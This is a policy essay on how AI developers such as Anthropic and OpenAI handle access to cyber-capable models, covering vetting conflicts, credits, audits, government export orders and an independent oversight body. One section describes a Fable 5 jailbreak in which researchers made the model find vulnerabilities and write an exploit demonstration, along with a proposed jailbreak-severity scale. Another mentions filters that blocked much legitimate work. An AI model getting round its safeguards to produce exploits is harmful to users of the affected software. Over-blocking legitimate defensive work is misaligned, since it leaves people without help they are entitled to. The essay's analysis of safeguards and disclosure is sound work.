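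In February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that searches customers' code for vulnerabilities. Shares in JFrog, which sells software supply-chain tools, fell nearly 25% that day, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. CrowdStrike's fell about 11% on the next full trading day. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* argues that investors were partly wrong, because CrowdStrike doesn't analyse code. Companies that sell scanners for known patterns of mistakes have the most to fear. They may also want Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic controls access to those.

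Anthropic has sometimes put its own product ahead of defenders' direct access to its models. In August, it let customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, but it told members of its Cyber Verification Program that Mythos-class access was "to follow", and they waited until October. Some security companies did better, because the model also reached defenders through partners' products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this route. Anthropic had a safety reason for the order, since a scanner gives a criminal less to work with than direct access does. But the order would also make sense if Anthropic wanted to sell more scans, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

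The programme's rules create a similar problem. A security company that wants to build a product on these models has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Anthropic would find that information useful if it were planning a competing product.

Sales staff have also been involved in the application process. In July, Anthropic told customers who had a sales representative to contact that person about the programme. Applications now go through a separate portal, but customers on Amazon's Bedrock service still ask their account team about the data retention exemption they need to join. Some programme members are also Anthropic's business partners. CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner, is bringing its Falcon platform to Anthropic's marketplace, where customers can pay for it with money they have already committed to Anthropic. If Anthropic rejected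 a competitor of CrowdStrike, that company could reasonably wonder whether this business relationship affected the decision.

Anthropic has no blanket ban on competitors. Cycode, which sells code security, joined the programme, and so did the security company ArmorCode (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). But companies rarely announce that they were turned down, so these cases can't show whether Anthropic treats rivals as well as other applicants. ABI Research accepts that it was practical to start with the largest software companies, since flaws in their products would do the most damage, but warns that this strengthens companies that already dominate the market.

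Anthropic should separate the staff who vet applicants from the staff who sell to them, and should not tie the vetting staff's bonuses to revenue. It should also publish how many applicants it rejects and how many of those are competitors. A stricter rule would require Anthropic to give approved competitors each new model on the same day as its own security products. In August, that rule would have required Anthropic either to finish its vetting system sooner or to make Claude Security's customers wait until October.

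### When a principle suits the business

In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI argued against confining powerful models to a few chosen partners, weeks after Anthropic had done that with Glasswing. Each position suited the company that took it. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use its technology each week, so it has more to gain than most companies from a principle of broad access. That month, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo about OpenAI's strategy and its chief competitor that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by elites, according to Platformer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called such attacks a caricature.

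Dresser also wrote that Anthropic had failed to buy enough computing power. If she was right, Anthropic would have struggled to serve Mythos to everybody anyway, so restricting it cost the company less than it seemed.

None of this shows that either argument is wrong, since a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. People can check the claims behind both arguments regardless of who made them. OpenAI's argument depends on how soon attackers will have similar models and on how much small defenders could do with access. Anthropic's depends on whether filters can stop attackers without stopping defenders. In June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. A week later, it released Fable 5 with filters that were strong but blocked a lot of legitimate work.

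Both arguments can also be right about different models, because restricting a model does less good once attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI presumably lost sales by limiting GPT-6 Cyber to a small group in November, so that decision is better evidence that the company takes the danger seriously than anything in its April plan.

### Reporting their own results

Anthropic promised at the start of Glasswing to report the results itself. When it expanded the programme in June, it said partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The number of flaws found goes up with every scan, even if nobody fixes them. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

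In Anthropic's defence, critics know about that 12% because the company publishes it. In October Anthropic also wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Companies don't often admit such things, although Anthropic did so in a post launching new programmes to deal with the problem.

An outside audit would be better than relying on developers' candour. An auditor could pick 200 reported flaws at random and check whether the maintainer agreed with each report, released a patch and got it to users. If 12% of all reported flaws had been patched, the sample's estimate would usually be within about 4.5 percentage points of that figure. At four hours per flaw, the audit would take 800 hours, which would cost very little compared with $100 million in credits.

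The audit's main risk is a leak, because the auditor would see details of unpatched flaws. Open-source maintainers or a public agency should appoint the auditor, because an auditor whom Anthropic could replace after an unfavorable report would have a reason to write favorable ones.

### Free credits and later prices

Credits let defenders build their work around a model before they have to pay for it. Once Glasswing's credits ran out, participants would pay Anthropic $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview and $125 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Suppose a security team has the model read 2 billion tokens of code a month and write 100 million tokens of findings and patches. Its monthly bill would be

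2,000 × $25 + 100 × $125 = $62,500.

If about 200 participants had shared the $100 million equally, each would have had $500,000, enough for eight months of this work. When that ran out, a participant's team would already have connected the model to its systems, written instructions for it and measured how often it makes mistakes. Another company's model might be cheaper, but the team would have to repeat much of the setup and testing to switch.

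It is too early to know how many defenders will end up in this position. One possible precedent is Microsoft, which gave US agencies free security products after the SolarWinds attack, in which spies had entered government networks through a software update. In December 2024, Security Guard Magazine reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was examining how those offers had led to costly subscriptions. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

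Anthropic announced its later prices on the same day as the credits, so participants could plan for them. A defender with no budget may reasonably prefer eight free months to none. Still, developers could promise not to raise prices for two years, or pay into a fund that lets defenders choose any supplier's model. With the fund, each dollar of help would cost a developer more because it could no longer provide its own product at cost, so it would probably give less.

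### Learning about other people's flaws

Defenders who use the strongest models reveal much of their work to the developer. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. The monitoring records may include working exploits for unpatched software, some of which belongs to Anthropic's rivals. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic in selling AI models and, as a Glasswing partner, scans its own systems with Mythos.

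There is good evidence that developers have the opportunity to use customers' records against a customer or rival, but no public case of one doing so. Anthropic already restricts and logs its reviewers' access to these records. Those controls would be stronger if the contract also barred reviewers from telling product or sales teams what they had seen, and if customers could have an outsider inspect the log. Letting customers hold their own records would protect them more, but it makes misuse by customers harder to catch.

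Reviewers can also learn of flaws they ought to report. Suppose a bank's red team uses Claude to find a flaw in a firewall that hospitals also use, and an Anthropic reviewer sees the exploit. Keeping quiet would protect the bank's confidentiality but leave the hospitals exposed. A fair rule would require Anthropic to ask the bank to report the flaw, and to tell the firewall's maker if the bank hasn't done so within a week. Some banks might not sign a contract with that rule.

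### Playing down incidents

A developer that has had an accident usually knows the most about it and has the most to lose by explaining it. For instance, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in left out the prompt the company had given its agents. The dispute over Fable 5 in June shows that a developer's account can be hard to judge even when it is probably right.

Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On the day the US government acted on this finding, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the action "a misunderstanding" and described the flaws Fable found as minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including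 the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. The post also reported that government testers at CAISI considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic chose the models, ran the comparison and relayed CAISI's opinion.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

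- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

A shared scale for jailbreak severity would help, because governments and developers have no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. But developers could use two of the scores in their own interest. A developer can lower the first score by comparing its model with the strongest rivals it can find. The last score rises when a technique appears online, so publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating and gives the developer an argument against letting researchers publish.

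CAISI or AISI could do the scoring instead, and researchers could have a guaranteed right to publish after 90 days. Some jailbreaks will still work by then, so publication will sometimes help attackers. Researchers could limit the damage by describing what the jailbreak achieved and leaving out the exact wording. For accidents with test agents, developers should give outside investigators the full records, as OpenAI partly did after the Hugging Face break-in, and let them publish without approval. Lawyers will dislike this because the records could be used in court.

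### Governments and foreign defenders

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier. The government knows useful things, such as which companies are fronts for foreign spies, but it also has its own interests. If a team in France wants to use Claude to test the French power grid, the US government takes part in the decision.

The government has been in conflict with Anthropic for most of the year. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). A federal appeals court has since upheld the label, but a California court found that a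 parallel label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came during this dispute. It was the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Everyone lost access because the company couldn't check users' nationality.

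Americans got Mythos 5 back first, when the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and agencies on 26 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign Glasswing partners. That day a European Commission spokesman said the Commission still hoped to get Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Some early Glasswing members had kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* attributes their continued access to the wording of the export rule rather than to any judgement about who deserved it.

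Fortune (2026) reported that many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their technology. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagrees. It considers the episode a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and sees no sign that Europe was the target. That seems right, but a hospital in Lyon that loses its security tools is equally exposed whether or not the harm was intended. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Having a second American model would only partly solve the problem, because government concerns also slowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month.

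Governments can also have a reason to leave a flaw unfixed, because their spies may want to use it. In 2017, criminals spread the WannaCry ransomware using an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and it disrupted hospitals across England. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give US agencies early access to its most capable models and advance copies of its threat reports, and to take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse. All of this could help agencies protect people, but agencies could also learn about flaws before the software's maker does. Anthropic's published promises don't require the government to help fix the flaws it learns about.

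A developer under this much pressure may find it hard to refuse. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that an open fight with the White House could disrupt the sale. Anthropic has resisted at times, and reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The simplest protection against governments hoarding software flaws is a rule that developers tell the maintainer of the affected software no later than they tell any government. Intelligence agencies would then lose some chances to watch foreign attackers. Allied agencies could vet their own countries' applicants for access. Britain's NCSC, for example, would vouch for a British power company. More vetters would mean more mistakes, and Washington could still overrule them. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block dangerous releases through a transparent process based on technical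 facts. Requiring written reasons and a quick appeal would slow the government in a real emergency, though a court could review an urgent order afterwards. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the suspension but said it showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox.

### Would an independent body do better?

Each remedy deals with some of these conflicts and leaves others alone.

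| Remedy | Where it helps most | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published admission criteria, with an appeal | Unexplained refusals | Criminals learn what a good application looks like | The developer still writes the criteria |
| Separating sales from vetting | Favours for big customers and partners | Slower decisions by people who know the customer less well | Both teams have the same chief executive |
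| Outside audits | Flattering statistics | Another organisation sees unpatched flaws | An auditor can't let anyone in |
| Guaranteed right to publish | Hidden incidents and jailbreaks | Some reports help attackers | Access and prices |
| Independent body | Choosing who gets access, and hearing appeals | Years of negotiation, and a risk that large firms control it | Government orders |

Anthropic already publishes most of its criteria. Rejected applicants can try again, but Anthropic describes no way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Adding one would take fairly few resources. A small outside panel could review the full file and give the applicant only a general reason for its decision, so criminals would learn little from it.

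An independent body could go further by running the whole programme. Anthropic suggested something like this in April 2026, and *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* discusses how it might work. Its author helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what people may post. The essay argues that an industry can police itself credibly if independent experts make the assessments, staying out puts a company at a disadvantage, nearly everyone takes part, and a regulator, insurer or court backs the decisions.

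The essay's precedents meet these conditions in different ways. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a shared safety institute, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against all of them. FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers, works under a government regulator. Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that certifies products, has power because insurers, shops and building codes rely on its mark. Cloud companies could give the AI body similar power by refusing to carry models from developers that don't join.

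A developer's promises could also be legally enforced without a new law from Congress. When a US company publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission can treat that as deception. An advertising industry body that relies on this threat has taken more than 120 actions against companies. A developer that promised to accept an outside body's decisions on access would face the same risk if it broke that promise.

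The body could end up protecting its members from competition. Glasswing's partners include several of the largest technology companies, and some of them compete with each other and with the firms that want to join. Singh, in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*, warns that the project could break competition law and wants regulators to oversee it to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* raises a similar concern about rivals having to beg incumbents for licences. It also notes that American nuclear power got safer after 1979 but stagnated for decades.

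The body should therefore have a narrow job. It could decide who gets into the access programmes, hear appeals and appoint the auditors, while governments decide which models are too dangerous to release. Open-source maintainers, small utilities and foreign defenders should hold enough seats to outvote the developers and their largest partners. Developers would fund the body through a levy fixed several years ahead, so that none could cut the budget after losing a case. OpenAI would probably join a body with these rules more readily than one led by Anthropic, and it would have good reason to, since it has complained about companies that pick their own partners.

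Setting this up could take years, and models change every few months. A developer could reduce its conflicts sooner, without anyone else's agreement, by publishing its rejection figures, moving vetting out of its sales process and giving testers a firm right to publish. Foreign defenders would still have the problem they had in June, because an American body would have to obey an export order just as Anthropic did. Their best protection is a tested open-weight model on their own machines, even if it is some months behind.
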